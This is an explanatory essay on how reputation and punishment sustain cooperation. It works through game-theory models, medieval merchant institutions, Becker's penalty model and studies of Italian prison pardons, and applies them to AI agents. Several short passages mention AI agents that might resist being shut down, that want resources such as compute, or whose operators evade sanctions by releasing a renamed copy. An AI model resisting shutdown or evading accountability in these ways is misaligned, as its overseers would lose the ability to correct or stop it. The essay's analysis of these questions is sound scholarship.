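# Reputation and punishment as supports for cooperation, and what happens when agents can be copied, deleted or not identified

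## What must be true of an agent before reputation or punishment can discipline it?

Reputation and punishment are two ways to get people to keep agreements they could profit from breaking. Merchants who cheat get a bad name and lose trade, and a court can fine them and jail those who refuse to pay. Reputation and punishment both work by changing what a cheat can expect later. Economists study them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Historians have traced them through medieval European merchant communities and the growth of states. Online marketplaces such as eBay apply a version of them through customer ratings.

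Reputation and punishment developed among humans, and they depend on facts that hold without anyone's effort. A person has one body, cannot easily become someone else, and usually expects to be alive next year. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, whether a person, a firm or a program, and some agents lack these properties. A swindler with false passports is an old example, and the holder of an anonymous account is a newer one. Recent writers focus mostly on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, because an operator can rename, copy or delete one in moments.

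Trust also depends on things other than reputation and punishment. In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) lists four supports for it: people's innate morals, their concern for their reputations, the laws they live under, and security technologies that limit what they can do. He describes morals and reputation as informal and personal, and says laws and technologies scale better and so let strangers cooperate. These categories overlap. A *Book Review* of *Liars and Outliers*, the 2012 book in which Schneier first set out the scheme, remarks that moral and reputational pressure are sometimes very close, and star ratings on a taxi app are reputation run by a technical system. The division still shows that a study of reputation and punishment leaves out morals, which can lead someone to return a lost wallet when nobody is watching, and security technologies such as locks,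 which can stop a thief who fears neither punishment nor a bad reputation.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. To defect is to take the selfish action; in trade, to cheat. Picture two merchants in different ports who swap goods by sea, each packing a crate before the other's arrives. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, gives each merchant these payoffs:

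| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Merchant defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

The extra profit from cheating an honest partner, g, and the loss an honest merchant suffers when cheated, ℓ, are both positive. Wolitzky also assumes that g is smaller than 1 + ℓ, so the pair together earn less when one cheats the other than when both are honest.

If the merchants trade only once, each does better by sending rubbish, whatever the other sends. If the other sends good cloth, a merchant gets 1 + g for sending rubbish and 1 for sending good cloth. If the other sends rubbish, he gets 0 for sending rubbish and −ℓ for sending good cloth. Both therefore send rubbish and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by sending good cloth.

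Now let them trade every season with no fixed end. Future profit counts for less than present profit, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight an agent puts on the next period relative to this one. Suppose each merchant follows a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other cheats, then defect for ever. A merchant who stays honest earns 1 in every season, which is worth

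1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A merchant who cheats earns 1 + g this season and 0 in every season after it. Honesty pays at least as well when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, and this rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

If g = 1, cheating doubles the season's profit, and the merchant stays honest only if δ is at least 1/2. Cheating is then worth 2. Honest trade is worth 2.5 in all at δ = 0.6 but only about 1.67 at δ = 0.4, so the merchant cheats at the lower value. A larger gain from cheating means the merchant must be more patient to stay honest, and at g = 9 the threshold is 0.9.

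The loss ℓ drops out because a merchant deciding whether to cheat a partner known to be honest doesn't risk suffering it. It does matter to a merchant who doubts the partner and must decide whether to go first. The threat is also credible. Defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect anyway, so the injured merchant gives up nothing by carrying out the threat.

When the condition holds, cooperation can last, but it won't necessarily happen. If each merchant expects rubbish from the start, each does best to send rubbish, however patient they are. Permanent retaliation is also very harsh when people make mistakes, since the trade would end for good if seawater spoiled one crate and the recipient took it for fraud.

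### The general condition

Most real dealings have other payoffs and milder punishments, but the comparison keeps its shape. An agent refrains from cheating when

gain from cheating now < δ × (value of its future with a good record − value of its future after cheating).

A record is the information about an agent's past conduct that a new partner can see. In the merchants' game, the gain is g, the future with a good record is worth 1/(1 − δ), and the future after cheating is worth nothing. These values give the same threshold as above, at which the merchant is indifferent.

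*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes the same comparison for a seller or software agent whose reputation brings in business, and calls the difference between the value of cheating and the value of staying honest the "temptation function". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles 100 coins of its customers' money each month, keeps 5 as its fee, and could steal 60. Stealing gains it 55 more than a month's honest work. If δ is 0.95 and an agent that cheats never works again, it would lose future fees worth 5 × 0.95/0.05 = 95, so it stays honest. If it can return under a new name and earn 3 a month, it loses only 2 a month, worth 38 in total, so it cheats. If it must also post a deposit of 20 that it forfeits by cheating, the gain falls to 35, slightly less than the 38 it would lose, so it stays honest. Gatta and colleagues also include the cost to an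 honest agent of having its money locked up, which reduces the profit that makes honesty worthwhile.

A less obvious result from Gatta and colleagues is that a very good record can make an agent more tempted to steal. Such an agent has more future business to lose, but customers also entrust more to it. Gatta and colleagues prove that temptation rises with reputation when an improvement in the record adds more to the sum the agent could take today than to the value of its future honest business. Their model averages out individual reviews, so luck has no part in it, and the conditions they give are sufficient rather than necessary. The warning holds without those details, because a long clean record is evidence about past temptations and the next one may be larger.

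### Who does the punishing

The inequality does not specify who makes the future worse for a cheat. In the simplest case the victim does, by refusing to cooperate again. This is the only punishment in the merchants' game, and it fails once the cheat can leave. Wolitzky analyzes a market in which partners can part whenever they like and find new ones who know nothing of their past. If everyone there cooperated from the first meeting, an agent who cheated each partner and left would earn 1 + g every period while an honest agent earned 1, so universal cooperation would soon break down.

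Under community enforcement, people other than the victim punish a cheat, usually by refusing to deal with them. This can work even when the victim and the cheat never meet again. An eBay buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, so the buyer has no future business to withhold. But if the buyer leaves a bad rating, the seller's next customers can see it and refuse to buy. Community enforcement therefore needs a record of the cheating that reaches the people the cheat tries to deal with next.

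Fines, seizures and lost licences directly reduce the gain from cheating, whether or not anyone is willing to trade with the cheat in future. A cheat who stands to make g, and who pays a fine F with probability p, expects only g − pF. This trade-off is at the centre of the economist Gary Becker's model of penalties. But someone has to impose the fine, and needs a reason to do so. Wolitzky describes work with the economist Daron Acemoglu on this problem. If the whole community responds to one act of cheating by permanently ceasing to cooperate, the enforcer has nothing left to gain from the community and no motive to punish anyone. Their better arrangement lets cooperation resume, provided that the enforcer has punished the cheat.

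The prospect of years lost to confinement enters the inequality as a fine does. Confinement also incapacitates, which means that it prevents further offences whether or not the threat deters. A pickpocket who never thought about prison still cannot steal from shoppers while locked in a cell. Dismissal also works in both ways to some extent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sorts the sanctions available to a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) and to the law into ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as stigma. Ending the relationship stops an agent from acting in the principal's name even if the prospect did not deter it, which matters for agents that threats do not influence. Kolt adds, however, that shutting down an AI agent may cause losses where much depends on it, and may be hard if the agent can resist.

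### Five conditions

The terms of the inequality give five conditions for disciplining an agent: others observe its conduct, they can tie that conduct to a lasting identity, it has a future, it has something to lose, and somebody can reach it.

Observation need not be perfect, but agents must be more patient when cheating is noticed less often. Suppose the merchants' partners notice cheating only half the time and never accuse the innocent. The expected loss from cheating halves, and with g = 1 the required δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If they notice one time in ten, the required δ rises to 10/11.

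Observing an agent's misconduct does not help to discipline it if the consequences fall on someone else. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. More generally, they argue, a sanction deters only when it falls on whatever holds the goals that drove the act. States do much to establish people's identities. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that courts and credit-rating agencies both depend on legal registration, and that AI agents have no equivalent. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, gives AI agents a public identifier to which customers can attach ratings. But as Gatta and colleagues observe, it does not tie the identifier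 to any accountable person, and an operator who dislikes the ratings can create another identifier.

The third condition is that the agent has a future, which is reflected in the discount factor δ. In some of the models that Wolitzky surveys, δ is the chance of surviving to the next period, so a perfectly patient agent with a one-in-ten risk of disappearing each season behaves as if δ were 0.9. A known end date is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. In the final season, both merchants cheat because they have nothing left to protect. Knowing this, they have nothing to protect in the season before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

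An agent with a long future may still have little to lose. Wolitzky describes a study by Dean Karlan and colleagues of borrowing in two shantytown communities in Lima. The study treats friendships as collateral, so the most a person can credibly promise to repay depends on the value of the relationships that default would destroy. Someone with no friends to lose cannot borrow on these terms. Similarly, lawyers call a person judgment-proof if they have too few assets for a penalty to cover the harm they did.

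Whether AI agents have anything to lose is disputed. Kolt argues that they do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. He argues that building in those desires would backfire, because an agent that wanted money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that wanted freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent need not want money for its own sake. They argue that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal, and will avoid acts that deprive it of those resources if it learns of the penalty in time. This seems right for an agent whose goals outlast its current task, but the penalty would not deter one that only wants to finish that task. Nor would it prevent harms that come from incompetence, which Kolt thinks is often the trouble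 with AI agents, because a threat can only change what an agent chooses to do.

Punishments differ in how much access to the cheat they require. A court that fines an agent needs assets it can seize, and police must find an agent before they can confine it. A boycott requires much less, since those who refuse to trade need only recognise the cheat when it turns up. Medieval courts made use of this through outlawry, which withdrew the law's protection from offenders and left private people free to punish them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a similar penalty for AI agents, in which they would lose the registration they need to make legally protected transactions.

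Reputation and punishment can fail to discipline an agent for different reasons. An agent that changes its name breaks the tie between its conduct and its identity, because the bad record stays with the old name and the agent need never fare worse than a newcomer. Copying also breaks that tie, since a penalty on one copy leaves the others working. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", changed by one per cent. An agent that its operator will delete after the task has no future that a penalty or a bad reputation could make worse. A hidden agent may go unobserved, or others may see what it does but be unable to reach it.

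## How did merchants trust strangers before there were strong courts?

Medieval merchants who traded between cities had to meet these conditions with little help from the state. A court in one city could rarely act against a debtor who had gone home to another, and nobody carried reliable proof of identity. Merchants still gave credit, sold goods for later delivery and entrusted cargo to others. Economists and historians have proposed several institutions that could have made this safe. They differ mainly in how much anyone had to know about the person making the promise. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century mostly dealt with people they knew by name and family. At a fair with a record-keeping judge, traders could be strangers to each other as long as the judge could recognise them. Where towns were responsible for their merchants' debts, a lender could trust a stranger if he knew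 which town would pay.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business around the Muslim-ruled Mediterranean. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored old papers that might contain the name of God. A merchant in Fustat who sent pepper to Palermo needed an agent there to sell it, and could not see what price it sold for. The agent could report a lower price, neglect the work or disappear with the goods. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that agents mostly stayed honest because those who cheated risked losing work with the whole group. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) defends that account against its critics.

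The traders mostly hired one another. Only about 2 per cent of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims often worked together in other business. Of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters, 71 per cent both employed agents and served as agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. Because most traders did both, they could put pressure on a suspected cheat by withholding money they owed him.

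Merchants reported cheating in their business letters. About 15 per cent of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour, and agents protected themselves by naming witnesses who could confirm their reports. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was rumoured to have embezzled money from a Maghribi elder. By Greif's account, merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped using him as an agent. Abūn complained to a former associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif cites, Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or extending his network.

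Greif argues that even a merchant whom Abūn had never harmed had reason not to hire him, because a known cheat has less to lose and so costs more to keep honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could gain 18 by cheating and that δ is 0.9. Each season there is also a one-in-five chance that his job ends for some unrelated reason, such as his employer's bankruptcy. An agent with a clean record would find another merchant at once, so his future fees are worth nine times one season's fee, and a fee of 2 keeps him honest. If nobody else will hire a known cheat, his future fees last only as long as his present job. They are worth about 2.6 times one season's fee, so his employer would have to pay him 7. A merchant therefore does better to hire an agent with a clean record if he can find one.

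This argument depends on what merchants expect of each other. It doesn't require them to want revenge, to believe that someone who has cheated once has a worse character than other people, or to punish merchants who hire cheats. If merchants expect others to keep hiring a cheat, he has as much to lose as any other agent and costs no more to employ, so nobody has a reason to shun him. Greif thinks the Genoese had roughly this expectation, and so relied more on courts and on the individual merchant's threat to dismiss his agent.

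Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this history. They say that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents abroad, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of traders existed. But they accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

Some of the disagreement is over translation. Edwards and Ogilvie read one of Abūn's letters as saying that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered, and that Hebrew has a different term for a law court. Much of the rest is over how many legal disputes the sources record. Greif finds at most four about agency among Maghribis in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. In the main published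 collection of 745 documents, he counts at most six court papers from such disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie object that papers in Arabic script, which Muslim courts required, were less likely to end up in the synagogue's store. Greif answers that plenty of legal papers about estates, marriages and real estate did end up there, in both scripts. Nahray ben Nissīm, the most prominent Maghribi trader of his time, went to Jewish and Muslim courts over estates, but no surviving document shows him suing an agent.

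Counts of court cases are weak evidence for either side because, as Greif himself notes, a court that deterred cheating perfectly would leave as few cases behind as a court that nobody used. Individual lawsuits are better evidence, and they suggest that courts had limited reach. One trader formed a partnership in about 1075, received neither accounts nor money from his partner, and sued only in 1085, after he heard that the man was in Fustat. Another, Yaʿqūb ibn ʿAllān, appealed to the court in Fustat several times against his agent in Tunisia without result. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about the agent's conduct. When news of the dispute reached Tunisia, traders there withheld money they owed the agent.

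Yaʿqūb used the court and gossip together, so his case fits parts of both accounts. Greif accepts that courts helped to make cheating public and to define what counted as cheating. So the two sides now agree that reputation mattered and that courts existed, but they disagree about how much the courts' power added. The best-known model of medieval trade shows how a court can be useful to traders even if it cannot force anyone to pay.

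### A judge who only keeps records

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) takes as its example the Champagne fairs, where merchants from northern and southern Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A merchant who sent poor goods might be far away before the buyer noticed.

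Their model uses the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which g is the extra gain from cheating an honest partner and ℓ is the honest partner's loss. They first suppose that everyone knows what everyone else has done. Traders can then keep each other honest even if no pair ever meets twice. Each trader cheats a partner who broke the rules in the previous round, and otherwise deals honestly. A cheat returns to good standing by dealing honestly for one round while his next partner cheats him. Nobody gains by departing from these rules if δ is at least g/(1 + ℓ) and at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ). The first condition makes cheating unprofitable, and the second makes it worthwhile for a cheat to accept his punishment.

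Then they remove the information. Traders meet once, know only their own past dealings, and can't affect what any future partner will know. Honesty then collapses completely. To restore it, Milgrom and colleagues add a judge who can investigate complaints and keep records but has no power to seize anything. Each round of trade now runs as follows:

1. Each trader may pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
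2. They trade, each dealing honestly or cheating.
3. A trader who paid for the query may complain that the other cheated, at a cost C.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards the victim damages J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J, because some value may be lost when wealth changes hands.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to later partners who ask.

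Traders deal honestly only when both have made the query and neither has an unpaid judgment. If a cheat refuses to pay a judgment, no one will deal honestly with him again, and he loses a profit of 1 − Q in every later round. He therefore pays if f(J) is no more than the value of those lost profits, (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The victim expects to be paid, so he complains as long as J at least covers the cost C of complaining. A trader deciding whether to cheat expects a complaint and a judgment, so he stays honest if f(J) is at least g. Traders pay for the query because a trader who skips it can't complain afterwards, so his partner will cheat him.

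The damages must be large enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than be shut out:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of g and f(C).

The range can be wide. In one of their examples, a trader who cheats gets seven times the profit of honest trade, so g is 6. The query costs a third of an honest trader's profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Damages that cost the cheat 6 therefore leave the victim 3, which exactly covers the cost of complaining. The system works if δ is at least 0.9. When it works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains or pays damages, and traders bear only the cost of the query, Q.

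The judge also needs a reason to be honest. He earns part of each query fee, but he could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report a judgment that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that such threats can fail if every trader expects a judge who has taken one bribe from him to keep demanding more until no profit is left. The trader would then rather miss a round of trade than pay the first bribe, and the judge would lose the fee he would have earned. This requires slightly more patience than the rest of the system. In the example above, δ would have to be about 0.91. They do not solve what they regard as the hardest case, in which a trader who really did cheat shares his takings with the judge to keep a judgment hidden.

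### Did the law merchant exist?

Milgrom and colleagues based much of their history on accounts of the "law merchant", a body of commercial law that merchants supposedly developed and enforced themselves. They wrote that by the end of the eleventh century it governed most commercial transactions in Europe and provided uniform standards in many places. The economist Bruce Benson, one of their sources, had argued that merchants obeyed its courts because other merchants would boycott anyone who did not.

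Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that a uniform customary merchant law could not have existed. Local customs usually changed when merchants carried them to new places, and the rules that did spread widely came from contracts and statutes. Merchants managed without a shared law because brokers and other intermediaries helped foreigners deal with local custom. Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, adds that local governments acted to protect legal rights, so merchants had little need for their own law.

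The proof that Milgrom and colleagues give does not depend on uniform law. Their judge must be able to tell whether someone cheated, but merchants at each fair could apply different rules as long as everyone there knew them. Kadens's second argument is a stronger objection. If local governments already protected merchants' rights, merchants may not have had the problem that a judge without coercive power solves. Milgrom and colleagues' own description of the fairs raises a similar doubt. They concede that merchants there did not have to query a judge before each deal, and suggest that control of entry to the fairs served the same purpose. But they also say that the authorities jailed merchants caught cheating at a fair. Greif (2006), in *The Institutional Foundations of Impersonal Exchange*, a chapter of his book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, points out that a known cheat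 would then stay away for fear of prison, whether or not other merchants boycotted him.

Greif's other objections concern identity. The model assumes that the judge knows who each trader is, but people often forged documents, and most commoners had no surname. A merchant with a bad record could send an agent to trade for him. A peasant from a nearby village could come to the fair once, take out a loan and vanish. The model is particularly vulnerable to such tricks because the judge records only unpaid judgments, so a newcomer looks the same as a veteran who has always paid. If a cheat could come back under another name, he would have no reason to pay damages, and his victim would have no reason to complain. Traders would then have nothing to fear from cheating, and the system would fail.

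### Towns that answered for their merchants

Greif's alternative is the community responsibility system, under which a town's merchants were liable for one another's debts abroad. Suppose a merchant from Lucca borrowed money in Florence and did not repay it. The lender complained to the Florentine court, which asked Lucca for compensation. If Lucca refused, the court could seize the goods of any Luccan merchant in Florence. Lucca then had to give up trade with Florence or risk further seizures, so if that trade was valuable, Lucca did better to pay and recover the money from the defaulter.

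In an invented example of Greif's model of this exchange, the borrower owes 110 with interest, the lender spends 2 on his complaint, and each town's court spends 3 on checking it. Lucca pays Florence 115 and fines the borrower 118. The borrower saved 110 by not repaying, so he ends up 8 worse off than if he had repaid. Lucca will do this if its future trade with Florence and the goods at risk of seizure are together worth more than the cost of the dispute. Florence must also prefer future lending to keeping all the Luccan goods within its reach, or it would have no reason to return them once Lucca paid.

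This works even if neither court is fair-minded. Lucca's court looks after Luccans, and it punishes one who defaults because the others would lose their trade if it didn't. The system also deals with the final-season problem from the first section, which would otherwise stop all lending in Greif's model because merchants there live for a fixed time. When an old merchant makes his last journey, his town still has younger merchants who want to borrow in Florence the next year.

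*History Lessons* (Greif, 2006) calls the resulting trade "impersonal" because a lender did not need to expect more business with the borrower, know his past conduct, or be able to warn his future partners. But the lender did need to know the borrower's name and town, since otherwise no one could punish him. People in the borrower's town could supply this information because they knew him personally. At the Champagne fairs, merchants from the same community often had their own lodgings, scribes and a consul with legal authority over them. A man who lived in the Luccan quarter was probably a Luccan, and a contract written by the Luccan scribe was evidence that Lucca would answer for it. At smaller fairs, townsmen travelled together, lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. A man's dialect also helped show where he came from.

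The evidence that this system existed is much stronger than the evidence for the record-keeping judge. Greif finds that 33 of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from the early twelfth century to 1300 mention it. By 1256, towns with about 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that allowed them to seize goods in this way. Under the charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a townsman whose default led to the seizure of a neighbour's goods had to compensate him, or lose his own property and be expelled. Courts used these powers, and Florence alone was involved in 36 known disputes, seizures or suspensions of trade between 1280 and 1298. Even university students in Bologna asked for protection from seizure over their countrymen's debts, as early as 1155.

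Greif's model also explains details he did not build into it. A town with its own long-distance merchants had a reason not to judge a dispute between two foreigners, because the loser's town might retaliate against those merchants. In Florence, only Florentines could ask the court to seize foreigners' goods. The Champagne fairs represented no such merchants, and their courts heard disputes between any foreigners.

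The charters and lawsuits do not show how much trade depended on the threat of seizure. Greif leaves open how important other institutions were, and the brokers and local governments that Kadens describes may have made many deals safe without that threat. (Merchant guilds instead protected traders by boycotting rulers who robbed them.) Honest disagreements between courts about the facts could also interrupt trade. Greif argues that these interruptions were needed to keep both sides truthful, because lenders could invent debts if towns always paid when accused, and borrowers could cheat if towns could refuse without consequence. In 1238 a woman called Beatrice asked Florence to retaliate against Pisa over a debt that a dead man's heirs owed her. Florence agreed after Pisa refused to pay, which put at risk the goods of Pisans who had never dealt with her.

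### Why the system declined

According to Greif, false claims about membership contributed to the decline. As towns grew, townsmen knew fewer of their neighbours, and outsiders learned enough about a town to pass as members. The historian Theodore Plucknett, whom Greif cites, found much trade in thirteenth-century England between foreign merchants and local people of doubtful status. It seems that people living near a town could pose as townsmen, cheat a foreigner and go home to the countryside, where the town's court had no power. At the fair of St Ives, creditors and courts spent a long time on disputes over whether a debtor belonged to the town they held responsible.

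Greif describes only one such case in detail, and it concerns a false denial of membership. In 1275, the court at St Ives held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of a Thomas Coventry of Leicester. They denied any connection with him and said he had never belonged to their community. Soon afterwards Coventry came to the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the claimants for damaging him with a false accusation. The claimants were Londoners, and London was exempt from the system. So a town could also escape its obligations by disowning a member, and a creditor had trouble proving the connection.

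English merchants may have been losing confidence by then. They could pay to register a debt with the royal chancery, which brought it under the common law. The surviving rolls contain one such entry for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271. The timing fits a loss of confidence, but the evidence is indirect because merchants could have had other reasons to register debts.

Greif thinks politics mattered more than fraud in the attempts to abolish collective liability for debts. Rich merchants could already borrow on their own reputation and on property they held abroad, so they gained little from their town's guarantee. They also had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize. Once such merchants controlled Florence, in the second half of the thirteenth century, they made a series of treaties to end collective liability. Defaulters had also begun to flee their home towns, which left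 those towns to pay the debts with nobody to fine. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence signed at least twelve treaties that let other cities detain its fugitives and committed it to detain theirs.

In England, a statute of 1275 abolished collective liability for debt. Another in 1283 acknowledged that merchants had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover debts. Collective liability continued in practice long after 1275. About 35 per cent of the mayor of London's surviving economic letters from the 1360s reflect its use, though many of these concern matters other than contracts.

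### If the history is wrong

A proof that an institution could have worked is not evidence that it existed. Greif warns against this mistake in his own field, because several quite different models can usually explain the same behaviour. Evidence that the institution never existed would not disprove the model either. Even if the Maghribis relied on courts for everything, a merchant would still do better to avoid a known cheat when he expects other merchants to do the same. Similarly, the theorem of Milgrom and colleagues applies to any group whose members can recognise one another and value future trade enough, even if no fair in Champagne ever worked that way.

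The political lesson that some writers drew from the law merchant has weaker support. Benson claimed that medieval merchants had run long-distance trade on boycotts alone, which would show that commerce can do without state enforcement. This is a historical claim, and the model can't replace the missing evidence for it. Milgrom and colleagues themselves thought state courts would eventually be cheaper, because a court that can seize a debtor's property spares every trader the cost of checking every partner's record.

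## What did states add with fines, prisons and identity papers?

A merchant community could refuse to deal with a cheat, and a town could pay his debts and fine him afterwards. A state with police and courts could take the cheat's money or lock him up, even if nobody in the market heard what he had done. These powers cost money to use, and they worked only against people officials could identify. A ruler strong enough to seize a cheat's goods could also seize everyone else's, so honest people needed some way to restrain the ruler too.

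### The size of a penalty and the chance of paying it

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The expected penalty is again pF, the chance of conviction times the size of the penalty. Suppose a thief could steal 100 coins, is indifferent to risk and would gain nothing from other uses of his time. If his chance of conviction is one in two, a fine of just over 200 coins will deter him. If it is one in a hundred, the fine must be just over 10,000.

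Both policies deter this thief equally well, but the second needs far fewer police and judges. Becker concludes that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He suggests that pressure to save on policing may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders and punished them severely.

Real offenders seem to differ from this thief. Becker cites evidence from American states that raising the chance of conviction usually reduces crime more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. In his model, this means that offenders enjoy risk. Where the punishment is prison, impatience could also explain this pattern. If an offender's discount factor is 0.8 a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only about a third worse to him, because the added years are far off.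 Becker also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

Becker recommends fines wherever offenders can pay them, because a fine moves money from the offender to the public and society as a whole loses almost nothing apart from collection costs. Prison takes away the offender's earnings and freedom, and other people must also pay for guards, buildings and food. He looks for the policy that minimizes the combined total of the net harm from offences, the cost of policing and the cost of punishment. If conviction were certain, the best fine would equal the harm done plus the cost of catching the offender.

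### When the offender cannot pay

Many offenders cannot pay fines. Becker cites a study in which about half the people convicted of minor offences could not. He therefore sees prison partly as a way to punish "debtors" to society, who lack money but can still lose time and liberty. He argues that a prison term should be lenient compared with the fine it replaces, because prison costs society more. He thought New York's 1965 law made prison harsh compared with the fine, since it allowed up to a year in prison or a fine of no more than $1,000 for the same class of offence.

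Creditors also used prison to keep debtors within reach. The English statute of 1283 on merchants' debts let officials sell a defaulter's movable goods. If he had none, they could hold him until he or his friends reached a settlement with the creditor. In 1776 the prison reformer John Howard counted 4,084 prisoners in England and Wales, of whom 2,437 were debtors. A debtor could usually leave once he had paid or settled, rather than after a fixed term. This put pressure on anyone who was hiding money or had relatives willing to help. It did little good against a debtor who had nothing, because he could hardly earn money in a cell. Parliament ended most imprisonment for debt in 1869, but kept it for some debtors who could pay and refused.

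Outlawry dealt with people whom officials could not reach. In medieval England, the county court called for an absent suspect at one meeting after another, and declared him an outlaw if he had not come by the fifth. The Crown then took his goods. At first anyone could kill an outlaw, though later law allowed this only if he resisted capture. Outlawry needed no prison and few officers, because it relied on the outlaw's neighbours to catch him. But they had to know who he was, so he could hope to start again under another name in a distant county.

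### Evidence from Italy's prison pardons

Prison can reduce crime by deterring people who might offend, or by holding people who would otherwise offend. These effects are hard to separate because longer sentences increase both. If burglaries fall after a state doubles its sentences, the change may have deterred some burglars, or the most active ones may still be in prison.

An Italian pardon in 2006 let economists measure the two effects separately. To relieve overcrowding, Parliament took three years off the sentences of most prisoners whose crimes dated from before 2 May. It excluded some crimes, including terrorism and Mafia-related crimes. Most prisoners with less than three years left went free at once, and on 1 August the prison population fell from 60,710 to 38,847. A former prisoner who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would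 also have to serve the time the pardon had suspended.

Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used this condition to measure deterrence. Two prisoners might have the same original sentence, but one began it a year before the other. If they are released at the same time, the first might have one year suspended and the second two. The second then risks an extra year in prison for any serious new crime, only because he started later. Both are free, so confinement cannot explain any difference in how often such people offend.

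Drago and colleagues followed 20,950 former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5 per cent went back to prison. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. Among people with the same original sentence, 12.9 per cent of those with shorter suspended terms returned, compared with 10.2 per cent of those with longer ones.

This design cannot fully isolate the effect of the threat, because someone with more time suspended has also spent less time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to offend, part of the measured effect comes from the shorter stay. Drago and colleagues cite research from the American state of Georgia that found time in prison made people less likely to offend, which would mean that they have underestimated deterrence. They found no clear effect on people with relatively long original sentences. Their study also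 provides little evidence about people who have never been to prison. Another study they cite, by David Lee and Justin McCrary, found that young Americans offended only slightly less once they turned 18 and faced adult sentences.

Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, used the same pardon to estimate how much crime confinement had prevented. Penalties had not changed for people who were already free, so a sudden jump in crime would come mainly from the released prisoners. Reported crime rose by 51 to 59 offences a month per 100,000 residents. They compared this rise with the fall in the number of prisoners and calculated that each year a person spent in prison had prevented 14 to 18 reported crimes. But the released prisoners also faced the threat that Drago and colleagues had measured, which cut their offending by an estimated 16 per cent. Allowing for that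 raises the estimate to between 17 and 21 crimes.

Thefts made up 70 to 90 per cent of the increase in crime. The amount of crime that prison prevents also depends on whom a country imprisons. Buonanno and Raphael found that each release led to less extra crime in provinces that had previously imprisoned more of their residents, as one would expect if those provinces were also locking up people who offended less often.

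Barbarino and Mastrobuoni (2012), in *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, studied eight earlier Italian pardons, passed between 1962 and 1995. A pardon might change whether would-be offenders expect another one soon. Each pardon applied nationwide, so this effect should have been much the same everywhere, and the study could remove it by comparing regions within the same year. Barbarino and Mastrobuoni estimate that when the prison population fell by 10 per cent, the loss of incapacitation raised crime by 2 to 3.5 per cent. The resulting crimes cost society about three times as much as keeping the prisoners inside would have. They conclude that Italy imprisoned too few people, but their evidence comes from pardons that did little to select the least dangerous prisoners.

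### Recognising the same person twice

The threat that deterred Italy's former prisoners depended on records. A court could add the suspended months only if it knew that the defendant was the same person who had left prison in August. For most of history, an offender could avoid being recognized by moving and changing his name.

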